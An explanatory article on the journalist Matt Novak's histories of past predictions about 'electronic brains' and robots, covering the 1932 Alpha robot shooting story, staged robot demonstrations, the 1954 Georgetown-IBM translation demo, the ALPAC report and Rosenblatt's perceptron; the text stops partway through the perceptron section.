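# Matt Novak's histories of "electronic brains" and predictions of thinking machines

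## Who is Matt Novak, and how does he investigate old predictions?

Matt Novak is an American journalist who writes about the futures that earlier generations imagined, with the jetpacks, domed cities, robot servants and push-button kitchens they expected people to have by now. Since 2007 he has run Paleofuture, a blog where he collects these predictions from old newspapers, advertisements, films and children's books and compares them with what came later. His subjects include thinking machines. Open Culture, a website on the arts and history, quotes him on the 1932 newspaper stories about a mechanical man that shot its inventor. In 2024 he began a post about a speaking machine of the 1840s by discussing OpenAI's new voice assistant.

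From the 1940s to the 1960s, newspapers and manufacturers often called a computer an "electronic brain" or a "giant brain". Edmund Berkeley, an early computer scientist, titled his 1949 book *Giant Brains*. The book was heavily technical but had a commercial publisher, and Gizmodo's *Giant Brains by Edmund Berkley, 1949* credits it with popularising the idea that computers could have cognitive abilities. When IBM demonstrated its 701 computer in January 1954, reporters wrote of a "giant brain" and a "robot brain", according to The Paris Review, and IBM itself called it "the most versatile electronic 'brain' extant". The machine ordinarily spent sixteen hours a day on calculations for nuclear physics, rocket trajectories and weather forecasts.

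A "thinking machine" is a machine that someone credits with reasoning, learning or understanding, not just calculating. People often used "electronic brain" and "thinking machine" for the same computer, but a speaker could call a computer a brain without believing that it thought. *The Rise and Demise of the Electronic Brain*, a study of computers in film and television from the 1950s to the 1970s, describes an MGM comedy in which a computer scientist shows a naval computer to three senators. He talks of its "cortex" and its "grey matter", but gives a qualified no when asked directly whether it can think.

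The term "electronic brain" could even refer to kitchen equipment. In Gizmodo's *The Electronic Brain Made Beef Stew (1959)*, Novak reprinted the end of a comic Chicago Tribune article about a housewife in the year 2000 whose appliances keep breaking down. She presses a button for 24 servings of stew, and the electronic brain makes 48. Nobody in the story supposes that the machine thinks. Judging whether a forecast of electronic brains came true therefore requires first finding out what the forecaster meant by the term.

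### The blog

Novak's first post on Paleo-Future, *Hello and Welcome*, is dated 22 January 2007. (He spelled the name with a hyphen in the early years.) He wrote there that he had found the word "Paleo-Future" as the name of a group on the photo-sharing site Flickr, but that his interest went back to EPCOT, the part of Walt Disney World in Florida devoted to the future. EPCOT opened in 1982, and Novak saw it as a child in the early 1990s. He told Laura June in a 2012 interview, *5 Minutes on The Verge*, that even then it had struck him as a 1980s version of the future.

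Novak started his blog for a writing class at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee that required every student to start one, according to a St. Paul Pioneer Press profile he partly reposted in *What the future didn't bring*. He told June that he had hesitated between past visions of the future and old comedy records as its subject. He never graduated, and he kept the blog as a hobby for almost five years while he held a day job. A Fort Worth columnist who interviewed him in 2009 described him as a marketing man by trade.

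Smithsonian magazine took the blog over in 2011, and Novak gave up the job. Smithsonian magazine's *Stories from Matt Novak* includes his work from those years, such as a long series on *The Jetsons*, the 1962 cartoon about a family of the future, and articles on a eugenicist's forecast of the human body in the year 2000 and a civil rights leader's 1970 prediction that Americans would elect a Black president. He also wrote for BBC Future and kept a second blog, "Time Machines", at the magazine Pacific Standard. In May 2013 he moved Paleofuture to the technology site Gizmodo. In *The Paleofuture Blog Has Moved to Gizmodo*, he told his Smithsonian readers that he would remain its sole author and stop blogging elsewhere. By 2023 he was publishing Paleofuture on its own site again, and he was still adding to it in 2025, although he has since shut its paid newsletter and refunded the subscribers.

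### What he does with a prediction

In his early posts, Novak puts the source and its year in the title, quotes a passage, adds a sentence or two of his own and links to similar items. In one week of April 2007, Paleo-Future (2007) featured a Westinghouse vice president's 1961 forecast of houses that families would take with them when they moved, a 1982 almanac in which the nations of the world sign a Computer Rights Pact in 2007, and a picture from a 1982 children's book in which robots decide that people are no longer necessary and hunt them down. Novak joked about the picture's effect on young readers. These posts are closer to collecting than to investigation, but the habit of dating everything and naming the speaker made his later work possible. It also lets readers see that the forecast of movable houses came from an executive at a company that sold household products.

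When the outcome of a prediction was clear, Novak said plainly whether it had been right. The futurist Hazel Henderson had expected production to become local, so that buying bread baked in a distant state would make no sense. Paleo-Future (2007) called this as wrong as a prediction could be, because food was travelling further than ever.

Most forecasts are harder to grade, because they get one part right and another wrong. Novak discussed an example in 2013 on WNYC's radio programme On the Media. In 1994 the newspaper company Knight Ridder made a video about a future tablet computer that would weigh under two pounds, with a screen as clear as print and stories that opened into video. The programme's host, Bob Garfield, thought the company had very nearly described the iPad. But readers in the video had to carry an electronic card to a kiosk to load the day's paper. Novak explained this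 by saying that many people in the early 1990s did not believe fast wireless connections would arrive even within twenty years.

He also records predictions that underestimated computers. Gizmodo's *Computers the size of a room (1970)* reprints a passage from a book of that year whose author knew about integrated circuits and allowed that very small computers "may emerge". The author still expected most computers to fill a large room, because of the tapes, punched cards, operators and piles of printed paper. Novak attributed this to a common failure to think exponentially. His archive therefore includes forecasters who promised too little as well as those who promised too much, which complicates any single lesson drawn from it.

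Besides whether a forecast came true, Novak wants to know what it reveals about the people who made it. The Irish Times singled out this side of the blog, and when Novak introduced himself at Gizmodo, he said his purpose was to study old futures because they give the most honest view of a generation's "greatest hopes and darkest fears". His standard example is *1999 A.D.*, a short film released by the Philco-Ford Corporation in 1967 that shows a household full of automatic equipment. A newspaper writer of the day joked that an "electronic kitchen computer" would be the new head of the household. In Gizmodo's *Computer May Rule Household in 1999 A.D. (1967)*, Novak pointed out that, despite the equipment, the family keeps the social and gender roles of 1967, and he filed the film under what he calls "ignored futures".

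Novak explained this lopsidedness in PBS's *Past Predictions*, a set of answers to viewers' questions, by tying twentieth-century futurism to the selling of consumer goods. He said companies paid to put flying cars and jetpacks in front of the public, while forecasts that challenged social or political norms reached fewer people because they didn't help sell anything. He added that forecasters favor spectacle because a reasonable prediction, such as a world five percent quieter or cleaner, doesn't sell books.

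Most of his material comes from his own collection, which includes comic strips, press photographs, magazines, toy ray guns and letters from the designer Buckminster Fuller. He told June that the vast majority of the printed matter had never been online. Much of the value of his posts comes from this, since he often works from originals that nobody else has looked at for decades. But he chose the items himself and has a taste for the strange, so the collection cannot show how common a given prediction was in its day.

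### The robot librarian

Judging an old prediction first requires establishing that it is old. Novak described this step most fully in *Were There Robot Librarians in the 1950s?*, published in Pacific Standard in 2013. An acquaintance on Twitter had sent him a photograph titled "Librarian 2.0", which appeared to show a robot-shaped machine from the 1950s that lent out books or directed visitors around a library.

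The wording "Librarian 2.0" bothered Novak first, because people did not use "2.0" to mean the next generation of a technology until the late 1990s. A sign-painter of the 1950s could hardly have meant it that way. He then asked how the machine would have worked. It seemed to hold only about eight titles, and he could not see how a machine of that period would have checked out a book. When he borrowed books at the Los Angeles Central Library, he scanned barcodes on his card and in each book, but librarians in the 1950s had nothing like that. Next he looked closely at the letters of "Librarian 2.0" and noticed that they were oddly pixelated.

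None of this proved that the picture was a forgery. The title might have been a later caption, the machine might have been a showpiece that never worked well, and a poor scan can roughen any lettering. Novak settled the matter with a reverse image search, which uses a picture instead of words to find other copies of it. He found the original photograph in the archive of Getty, the picture agency. It showed a cigarette machine at the Berlin Zoo in 1955, which someone had turned into a librarian using Photoshop.

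The true caption is almost as odd as the false one. The machine was a real talking robot that sold cigarettes in a public place in the 1950s. According to Getty, it thanked customers when they paid and gave them advice on road safety, while scenes of traffic accidents played in its eyes. Novak remarked that this left more questions than answers.

Knowledge of the period first raised the suspicion, and a search then found the original. Others can check such pictures in the same order. Without the original, the case would have stayed open, and a search can find an original only if somebody has put it online. Novak says that the material in his magazines often isn't online. He was also suspicious of a widely shared picture of a supposed "computer of the future" from 1954, which he called a hoax that surfaces whenever people discuss past visions of the future, and of Time magazine covers that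 seem to warn of global cooling. He found that most of those covers do not show what people say they show.

A genuine photograph can also mislead if the machine in it was not doing what the audience believed. Longreads' *The Hidden Truth About the Cold War Roomba* (2014) quotes Novak on the 1959 American exhibition in Moscow, where visitors saw what looked like an autonomous robot vacuum cleaner. The exhibition had such a device, he wrote, thanks to RCA/Whirlpool and some trickery. The object and the date were real, but the company's suggestion that the machine ran itself was doubtful. Claims about thinking machines need this kind of check most, because spectators see only the behaviour and must take its cause on trust.

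### Scepticism and the lone inventor

Interviewers have often asked Novak what he has learned from so many failed forecasts. In Education Futures' *Matt Novak takes us on a Paleofuture look into our hopes*, he answered that one should stay sceptical of any attempt to sum up a whole generation. He had found that approval of the Apollo programme among American adults rose above 51 percent only once, just after the first Moon landing. He suggested that the belief that everyone had supported it came from baby boomers who were children at the time and later told the story. The same caution applies to his own blog, since a headline about the future is poor evidence of what most of its readers expected.

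Novak sees no sign that forecasters are improving. He told June that people in 1900 were about as good at predicting 1930 as people in 1970 were at predicting 2000, "which is to say, not very good". He called this his humble opinion and gave no count to support it. He also applies a strict standard, arguing in the same interview that nobody has ever been correct because some detail is always off. By that standard, the Knight Ridder tablet fails along with the meal pill. He conceded to PBS that grading old predictions can be harder than making new ones, and that one of his readers will often call a forecast remarkably prescient while another calls the same forecast hopeless. His verdicts are therefore best read as informed judgments, and the dated sources behind them carry more weight. In the 2009 interview, which he reposted as Gizmodo's *The future of commuting took a left turn (2009)*,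 he said he had given up forecasting after seeing so many people get it wrong, and then predicted that he would drive a fossil-fuel vehicle until he died.

Novak told June that forecasts fail because one person or a small group draws up a vision of the future, while it takes a whole society to build one, and even the builders don't know what they will end up with. The same idea underlies his talk at the South by Southwest festival in March 2013, which SXSW listed as *Edison vs. Tesla & the Myth of the Lone Inventor*. An online cartoon had presented Nikola Tesla as the sole creator of the modern electrical world and Thomas Edison as the man who robbed him. According to Boing Boing (2013), Novak thought that Tesla's and Edison's supporters were both missing the point, because technology comes out of a messy process with many contributors and plenty of failures.

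Mental Floss' *The Myth of the Lone Inventor* reports Novak's evidence against the myth. Galileo Ferraris developed an alternating-current system in Italy in the mid-1880s, at about the same time as Tesla, but regarded it as a toy with no commercial potential. Edison's detractors say that others had made light bulbs before him. Novak called this partly true but said it took nothing away from the improvements that Edison and his large staff had made. In the 1960s, people in France and Russia had the idea for a computer network like the later internet, but they lacked the institutions to fund it. Novak thought the myth did practical harm because it benefits people who would like to owe nothing to the society around them.

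Novak's example from the history of automation was the driverless car, which the public associated with Google by 2013. The American military's research agency, DARPA, had worked on self-driving vehicles in the mid-1980s. In July 1997, test cars drove themselves along about seven miles of motorway in San Diego, and the Associated Press reported that a prototype automated highway should be running by 2002. Nobody built the highway, but Novak still thought the work contributed to engineers' later understanding of driverless cars.

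## What did Novak find behind press stories of machines with minds of their own?

In the autumn of 1932, newspapers across the United States reported that a robot in England named Alpha had shot its inventor, Harry May. Novak has written about the case at least four times, and he examines it in more depth than any other report of a machine acting on its own will.

In Gizmodo's *Alpha the Robot Shoots His Inventor (1932)*, Novak first retold the most dramatic version of the story. May was showing Alpha to onlookers in Brighton. He put a pistol in the seated robot's hand and crossed the room to set up a target. The robot, supposedly two tons in weight, stood up without an order. May told it to sit, but it stepped forward and raised the gun while people screamed. He put up his hand to protect himself, and the bullet shattered the bones in it. Alpha then obeyed an order to drop the gun and return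 to its chair. As a doctor treated him, May said he had always felt Alpha would turn on him some day.

Novak concluded that none of this happened, or that the papers had at least wildly exaggerated it. He found a much tamer account in just one newspaper, Utah's Ogden Standard-Examiner of 23 October 1932. The headline was still "Maker Is Shot by Robot He Invented", but in the article, a gun attached to the robot went off early while May was loading it and burned his hand. Such an accident could happen without the robot standing, walking, aiming or deciding anything.

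A version between these two also circulated. In Gizmodo's *Our Dread of Robots (1932)*, Novak reprinted an editorial from the Ruston Daily Leader of Louisiana, dated 27 September, almost a month before the Ogden article. In the editorial, the robot raises its revolver and fires just before May gives the command, but it doesn't advance on anyone or ignore an order to stop. May makes nearly the same remark as in the dramatic version, including his puzzlement that the robot fired before the signal. That remark fits a mistimed shot, but it would be odd if the robot had just crossed the floor with a pistol while May shouted at it to stop. This suggests that somebody added the walking and shouting to an existing quotation.

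The Louisiana editorial writer used the shooting to explain why people dread machines. Ever since Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the writer argued, authors had imagined artificial men escaping control, and these tales had become the modern ghost story. The writer thought people found a body without a soul more horrifying than a ghost, and easier to believe in. Novak later summarised the editorial as proclaiming that the era of Frankenstein had arrived. His summary is a little stronger than the original, which opens by saying that the fable had come "very close to coming true", although the writer later declares that a robot has shot its master. Novak thought the closing lines were accurate. They describe how mechanisation had changed daily life for everyone from farmers to printers, which was true whatever had happened in Brighton.

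### Alpha at Macy's

May took Alpha to the United States in 1934. In Gizmodo's *Coming to America*, Novak quoted Time magazine's report of a demonstration at Macy's in New York, and David Buckley's robot history page *Alpha* (2013) reprinted the whole article. Time's reporter saw a steel figure six feet four inches tall that could stand, sit, raise its arms and pull a trigger. Its feet were bolted to the floor. May said he had given the robot its current abilities only the year before, and if Alpha couldn't take a step in 1934, it is very unlikely to have taken one towards May in 1932.

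Time also reported that Alpha had once fired without warning and blasted the skin off May's arm from wrist to elbow. On another occasion, its arm dropped unexpectedly and injured an assistant so badly that he went to hospital. Novak thought the article helped to clarify the 1932 story, and in Pacific Standard's *Time Machine* he called May's injury a powder burn from a gun that went off prematurely. The exact injury remains uncertain, since a burned hand is much less serious than a skinned forearm, and May had a show to promote when he spoke to Time. But all the accounts include an unexpected shot, and a faulty mechanism or a careless loader would be enough to explain it.

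May made modest claims about how Alpha talked. In public he said that the robot had 20 or 30 answers recorded on wax cylinders. In private he told Time that a microphone turned a question into an electrical signal, and that a circuit picked out the pattern of rising and falling pitch. Each pattern closed a different set of switches, which started a particular recording or motor. Alpha could therefore answer "Seven" to "How many days in the week?" but had no reply to "A week has how many days?" Time's reporter wrote that the robot could not understand language.

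Novak thought it quite unlikely that Alpha responded to speech by itself, even in this limited way. Buckley argued that a hidden assistant ran the motors and either played the cylinders or spoke into a microphone. He pointed out that such pitch-recognition systems were unreliable even decades later. He also noted that in a Pathé newsreel of December 1934, Alpha responds to people speaking normally, without careful intonation. In a photograph of the inside of Alpha's chest, he saw what appeared to be two motors for the arms and a pair of electromagnetic clutches. Time's reporter had seen something like the inside of a radio there.

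The scene at Macy's fits Buckley's theory but doesn't prove it. Spectators had to use May's exact words, and Alpha sometimes stayed silent until May repeated them. Either an assistant waiting for a cue or a circuit tuned to May's way of speaking would have produced this behaviour. Either way, someone had prepared the answers, including a minute-long speech praising toast made in Macy's automatic toaster.

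### Why people believed the story

Novak attributes the stories mainly to the Great Depression. Factory workers feared that machines would take their jobs or already had, and he argued that stories about violent robots gave people something to blame. His later post for Gizmodo included photographs of Alpha and its pistol from 1935, the year it appeared at the San Diego world's fair. Citing a book by the writer Virginia Postrel, he added that by the end of the Depression, about 25 percent of jobless Americans thought automation had caused their unemployment.

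The figure shows that the fear was common, but it comes from several years after the Alpha story and concerns jobs, so it doesn't measure how many readers believed that a robot had shot someone. Novak infers their belief largely from how widely the story ran, but editors also print strange stories because they are entertaining.

He found better evidence for the timing in an advertising campaign by the American Federation of Musicians. Films with recorded sound had put theatre musicians out of work, and in 1930 the union set up a Music Defense League to fight back. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*, the league spent more than $500,000 on newspaper advertisements in the United States and Canada, with a robot as the villain. The robot fed musical instruments into a meat grinder in one advertisement and tried to soothe a crying baby in another. The union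 complained that 300 musicians in Hollywood now supplied the music for thousands of theatres. The robot stood for recorded sound, and no actual robot had replaced anyone. But by the time Alpha's story reached newspaper readers, they had been seeing drawings of a robot that stole people's livelihoods for two years.

Novak gave two further reasons in Pacific Standard. Technology seemed to be advancing so fast that a robot that could shoot someone seemed plausible, and the popular press rarely explained how robots worked. He found an exception in the July 1931 issue of Radio-Craft, a magazine for hobbyists. It showed readers, with ten circuit diagrams, how to build a copy of the "Iron Man" made by Paul Von Kunits, a New York radio engineer. The body was a costume suit of medieval armour, with pulleys to move the arms. An operator could control it with push-buttons or through a microphone circuit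 that reacted to different tones of voice. A furniture store on 57th Street leased the Iron Man for a month to "answer" shoppers' questions. Anyone who had read the article would have had good reason to doubt the reports about Alpha a year later, but the magazine had far fewer readers than the newspapers.

Not all of the decade's robot stories were frightening. Smithsonian magazine lists a post by Novak on boxing robots, in which the former heavyweight champion Jack Dempsey boasts that he could take a robot opponent apart and scatter its "brain wheels and cogs" across the canvas. Fear of unemployment explains the tone of the Alpha story better than it explains the general popularity of robots.

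### The person behind the robot

Novak wrote in Gizmodo's *Man or Machine? (1933)* that research on old robots usually means wading through "exaggeration, distortion, and lies". He had read hundreds of articles from the 1920s onwards, and they often described feats that would have been extremely difficult even for the robots of 2009. He was glad to find an easy case in the Oakland Tribune of 26 May 1933. The newspaper asked readers whether the figure in a photograph was a man or a machine, and Novak could see at once that it was a man wearing glass goggles.

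The trick lasted well beyond the 1930s. Gizmodo's *5 Robots That Were Actually Just Humans in Costume* includes Miss Honeywell, a supposed robot used to help sell products in the 1960s. According to the article, robotics attracts such fakes because it depends heavily on the excitement of live demonstrations.

The robot floor cleaner at the 1959 American exhibition in Moscow, which Novak had attributed to trickery, was part of a display called the Miracle Kitchen. The host of a promotional film said that the cleaner steered itself by sensing an electrical path in the floor, then returned to its cabinet to empty itself and recharge. Joe Maxwell, who had helped design the kitchen for the Detroit firm Sundberg-Ferar, gave a different account in a 2015 interview that appears in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Robot Tricks Were Used on Soviets in the 1950s, Too*. He said that a person behind a two-way mirror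 controlled the cleaner and the dishwasher by radio, which was simpler than installing sensors everywhere. He first said the reason was convenience more than any lack of technology, then conceded that the technology had been lacking too.

The modern example in the comparison is a 2024 Tesla event where the company's humanoid Optimus robots danced, chatted with guests and poured drinks. Many viewers assumed the robots were acting independently. Robert Scoble, a technology commentator who was there, reported that people were assisting them remotely, although he said after talking to a Tesla engineer that AI controlled their walking. When Scoble asked one robot how much of it was AI, it replied that "it might be some", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Beer-Pouring Optimus Robots Are Not Autonomous*. Remote control is not deceptive in itself. Walt Disney used it for his attractions at the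 1960s World's Fair, but he was openly putting on a show. The Moscow exhibitors, however, told visitors that the cleaner ran itself, and Tesla let its guests assume something similar.

### Computers at home, at work and in school

Novak has written far less about electronic brains than about robots. Computers usually appear in his posts as part of an imagined house, workplace or school. Paleo-Future (2007) has a passage about a "robot brain" that will run the home, operating the vacuum cleaner, lawn mower and cooker and reminding the family when the grass needs cutting. Despite its name, this brain would mainly switch appliances on and keep a schedule. The passage's bolder claim is that a robot called Quasar already exists and can walk the dog.

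Novak comes closest to a forecast of real machine intelligence in Gizmodo's *Will robots make people obsolete? (1959)*, which reprints an article by Sid Ross from the newspaper supplement Parade, dated 4 January 1959. Ross had asked the science-fiction writer and biochemist Isaac Asimov to imagine a society run by robots. In it, only a privileged few would have the right to work, the world would stop for the tiddlywinks championship, and suicides would soar because of boredom. Asimov argued that a machine could in theory do any human job if someone invented a robot brain "as complex and as small as the human brain".

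Novak mostly jokes about the illustration, in which a family leaps into a robot's mouth, and gives no verdict on the forecast. A verdict would be difficult because Asimov's claim was conditional and undated. The version of the article in the Detroit Free Press (1959) ends by calling these scenes possible "when and if man creates robots to do his work for him", so the absence of such robots in 1980 or 2000 couldn't have refuted the claim. Asimov took a bigger risk in 1965 by making predictions for 1990, which Novak sums up as jetpacks, mobile phones and a 30-hour working week.

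In *The Episode Where George Jetson Rages Against the Machine*, written for Smithsonian magazine, Novak used the Parade article more seriously, as proof that doubts about technology persisted amid the period's optimism. In the episode, from November 1962, a robot colleague called Uniblab coaxes George Jetson into criticising his boss and secretly records him. Novak considered it arguably the darkest in the series because its message to children was that a machine might replace them one day. Much less capable machines could provoke the same worry in real life. When the Biltmore Hotel in Los Angeles introduced a "coffee robot" in October 1967, Novak thought the newspaper coverage sounded both excited and terrified.

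The largest group of computer predictions Novak collected concerns schools. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Jetsons Get Schooled*, he linked them to the baby boom, which was filling American classrooms faster than the country could train teachers. A comic strip by the illustrator Arthur Radebaugh, dated 25 May 1958, presented a plan by Simon Ramo of the California Institute of Technology. Pupils would watch films and answer questions by pressing buttons, machines would adjust the pace to each child, and skilled teachers would periodically review the records. By August 1960 the National Education Association was trying to calm parents, as the Oakland Tribune reported under the headline "NEA Allays Parent Fears on Robot Teacher". At the New York World's Fair of 1964–65, visitors could try the Autotutor, a teaching machine nicknamed the "automated schoolmarm". A comic strip of December 1965 showed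 a robot teacher delivering lessons at twice the normal speed of speech.

Novak wrote in 2013 that the cartoons' fast-talking humanoid robots had yet to enter the classroom, though he joked that there were still 50 years to go before 2063, when The Jetsons is set. The Oakland Tribune article was about drill machines that already existed, which its headline presented as robot teachers, much as other headlines presented calculators as brains. A survey had found at least 25 different teaching machines in use in American classrooms. They told pupils immediately whether an answer was right and let them work at their own speed.

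A more careful forecast appeared in the September 1968 issue of Boys' Life, the magazine of the Boy Scouts of America. Smithsonian magazine's *1968′s Computerized School of the Future* quotes its sample lesson, in which a computer asks a boy to choose between "sit", "sat" and "set" and marks him wrong. Samuel Moffat, who wrote the article, warned that computers were too expensive to become a major force in education for some time, but he quoted a specialist who expected them soon to be as universal in schools as books. Novak saw a resemblance to the internet in Moffat's account of distant schools linked by telephone, and noted that the first message between UCLA and Stanford came a year later. The resemblance is loose, because Moffat was describing pupils in states such as Kentucky and Mississippi who were already using computers in California over long-distance lines, whereas the 1969 message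 went from one computer to another.

Novak also noticed small things that forecasters missed. In Gizmodo's *The Push-Button School of Tomorrow (1958)*, he remarked that designers of imaginary computer desks did not yet take a typewriter keyboard for granted. Radebaugh drew another desk in December 1960, this time for learning at home, and Gizmodo's *This 1960s Computerized Desk Was Supposed to Make Classrooms Extinct* concludes that people still dream of doing without the classroom. Novak was more generous to a picture in a 1964 children's encyclopedia of a girl doing her schoolwork with an "answer machine". In Gizmodo's *The Answer Machine (1964)*, he called its view of education exceptionally accurate compared with many other predictions, and was amused that the girl still needed a typewriter.

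## What was promised of the electronic brains, and what came of it?

The electronic brains in Novak's comic strips and magazine cuttings were mostly imaginary, but engineers had been building real computers since the 1940s, and the people who built and sold them made claims specific enough to check. Novak wrote a BBC Future column on machine translation in May 2012, but most of the evidence about the real computers comes from their builders, the organisations that paid the builders and the reporters who covered their work.

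### Berkeley's case for thinking machines

Edmund Berkeley got to know the early computers during ten months in Howard Aiken's laboratory at Harvard in 1945 and 1946. Berkeley (1949) argued in *Giant brains; or, Machines that think* that these machines could already think. He accepted that nobody could settle the question by looking inside a head, because scientists could not explain how a human brain adds 2 and 3. So he defined thinking by behaviour and looked for machines that behaved the same way.

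Berkeley concluded that a machine "can think" because it can do things we call thinking when people do them. He wrote that a person who adds 12 and 8 is thinking, and that we would say the same of a horse that could do sums. An ordinary adding machine handles ten-digit numbers, and Harvard's calculator added two 23-digit numbers in three-tenths of a second. Berkeley also counted a walker who reads a signpost and picks a road as thinking. Bell Laboratories' calculator made a similar choice when it tested whether a number was bigger than 3 and chose its next procedure based on the result. It could also store a map of Kalamazoo as a list of blocks and search it for 305 Main Street, much as a person would look up the address.

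The conclusion follows if such behaviour is all there is to thinking. But the standard is so low that an ordinary office adding machine in 1949 would meet part of it, as Berkeley's own example shows. The horse example also makes his case look stronger than it is. If a horse could add, we would say it was thinking because we would assume it understood something about numbers and could use that understanding elsewhere, whereas the adding machine could only calculate. Berkeley expected readers to disagree and said he would be glad if they did. He also admitted that he wrote about the machines as if they were alive, calling their capacity to store information "memory", because it made the subject vivid.

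His claim about thinking described computers that already existed, so no later event could prove it wrong. He also predicted that computers would lift a burden from people as great as the one printing had lifted from writing. That forecast was vague and undated, but few people would now call it wrong. His explanations of the hardware have lasted well too. Almost sixty years later, a reviewer at the blog Grand Text Auto (2007) found his chapter on punched cards still apt for anyone interested in the history of computing.

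### Sixty sentences of Russian

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated machine translation at IBM's headquarters in New York. An operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards in Latin letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment Demonstrated in January 1954*, thought the demonstration probably brought machine translation the most widespread and influential publicity it had ever received. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, had organised the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials. He went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and came back convinced that the field needed a public demonstration.

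In its press release *701 Translator* (1954), IBM called the computer a "brain" from the first sentence to the last, which announced that the 701 had produced its own "brain" child. But IBM also explained that the "brain" "cannot think independently" and could only follow detailed instructions prepared by people. The trade magazine Chemical and Engineering News repeated both messages in *Electronic Brain Translates Russian* (1954), crediting the brain with feats of genius and adding that "it just can't think for itself".

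Reporters watched the event together, but the published speeds differed widely. IBM boasted of two and a half lines per second. Plumb (1954) wrote on the front page of the New York Times, in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, that the English appeared "almost simultaneously", and gave a printing speed of eighty letters in two seconds. The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Electronic brain may be near as translator* (1954), gave 10 seconds for a translation. Most of the gap comes from the line printer, which ran at 150 lines a minute, according to Hutchins. That equals two and a half lines per second, so IBM's most impressive figure described the printing. Further down the release, IBM put the translation itself at six or seven seconds a sentence. Newsweek (1954) reported that this disappointed scientists who had studied the problem.

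The computer's dictionary had 250 entries, including whole words, stems and endings. The linguists, chiefly Paul Garvin, attached number codes to the entries, and the computer followed six rules for using the codes. For instance, the stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle". Its code, 121, made the computer check the next entry for a 221 or a 222. In *ugla* the next entry is the ending *-a*, which has the code 222, so the computer chose the second meaning, "angle". Another rule swapped two words, which turned the Russian *gyeneral mayor* into "major general".

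Before programming the 701, the linguists gave the same instructions to officials and others in Washington who knew no Russian, and these people also produced the right translations by hand. The demonstration's success therefore depended on the quality of the instructions. The computer carried them out quickly, but doing so required no knowledge of Russian.

### Why the method did not extend to ordinary text

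The linguists had chosen just over sixty sentences and written the dictionary and rules to suit them. Hutchins shows how much this simplified the task. The chemistry sentences followed a few patterns, such as "They prepare TNT" and "TNT is prepared out of coal". Each preposition had only two possible translations. There were no questions, negatives or subordinate phrases. Most of the sentences on other subjects, which impressed reporters more, used words that occurred in no other sentence, so the linguists had in effect written dictionary entries for those sentences alone.

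Some critics later dismissed the demonstration as fixed. Hutchins thinks this is partly unfair, because the chemistry patterns could have produced new sentences with more words in the dictionary. The general sentences could not be extended this way, because a new text would have needed new entries, and each new word could bring further meanings that the existing codes did not separate.

The rules also depended only on neighbouring entries. The New York Herald Tribune said the machine would one day cope with a woman who "taxied her plane on the apron" and then went home to do housework. To decide whether "apron" means tarmac or a garment, a translator must connect it with "plane" and "taxied" and ignore the housework. The word before it, "the", doesn't help. Dostert estimated that scientific and technical literature might need as many as a hundred rules, but more rules of this kind would still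 have missed clues elsewhere in the sentence or in the reader's knowledge of airfields.

Dostert was fairly careful in public. He said nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other, and he called the event "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flight. But he also predicted that in five years, or perhaps three, translation by computer in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". The Christian Science Monitor turned this into a prediction that a number of "brains" would translate all languages with equal ease. A year later Dostert was less careful, claiming that the experiment had produced "spontaneous, authentic, and clear translation".

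By the time his five years ended in January 1959, Georgetown had abandoned its 1954 method and split into four groups with different approaches, with money from the CIA. When the university tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct the computer's output, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation.

*Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. It defined machine translation as going from a source text to a useful target text without human translation or editing. The report came from ALPAC, a committee that the National Academy of Sciences formed in 1964 to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation.

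ALPAC printed four computer translations of one Russian article on space biology. In a list of laboratory animals, the system derived from Georgetown's work translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". The Air Force's system translated the cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". In a reading test that ALPAC cited, readers of raw machine translations in physics were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than with human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. They could get the gist, but with effort and at some risk of being misled.

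ALPAC invited readers to compare these samples with the sentences of 1954, which were ten years older but more readable. It called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that the committee ignored how limited the first experiment had been. But ALPAC did describe the early texts as simple or selected, and the results were deceptive because the people who funded research had taken a small, prepared sample as a guide to the general problem. The government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects in ten years.

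The committee also made an economic case. It found no shortage of translators, and the Air Force was paying $36 per thousand Russian words for corrected machine output when contract translators charged $33. Cheaper computers or a shortage of translators could have changed that calculation even if the output had not improved.

The report has a reputation for killing the field. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, counted only a few American institutions still at work, including Georgetown and the CIA. Pangeanic, a translation company, points out that research did not stop completely in 1966. Gordin (2016), in *The Dostoevsky machine in Georgetown*, dates the collapse to 1964, before ALPAC reported, and calls it temporary. ALPAC wanted the government to keep funding basic research on language and computers. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would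 someday be feasible but thought no one could predict when.

Yngve judged the matter best. In 2026 a reader can paste a Russian article into a free translation service or a chatbot and get fluent English within seconds, without anyone coding its vocabulary or editing the result. The systems still make mistakes, more of them in languages with little written material to learn from, and people still want a professional to check a contract or medical instructions. But the systems meet the practical goal that Dostert described and ALPAC defined. Dostert was right that it could be done, but he was wrong by decades about when, and also about the method, since today's systems learn from enormous numbers of examples instead of following a linguist's rules.

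### The perceptron

Work on learning from examples also dates back to the electronic-brain years. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed the perceptron to tell one kind of image from another without a programmer describing either. Rosenblatt (1958) used squares and circles to explain the design.

Light-sensitive points pass signals along random connections to a layer of "association units". In the simplest version, half of these units push the machine towards the answer 1 and the other half towards 0, and the side with the stronger total signal determines the output. Each unit has a strength, which Rosenblatt called its value. When an experimenter shows the machine squares and forces the answer 1, the active units on the 1 side gain value faster than those on the 0 side. Showing it circles and forcing the answer 0 strengthens the 0 side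 in the same way. A new square tends to activate more of the units strengthened by earlier squares than of those strengthened by circles, so the 1 side usually has the larger total and the machine answers correctly.

Rosenblatt calculated that with 100 units on each side and 100 examples of each shape, a perceptron would correctly classify a square or circle it had been trained on with a probability of 0.92, and a new one with a probability of 0.85. With unlimited training, both probabilities would approach 0.887. More units would bring them closer to 1.

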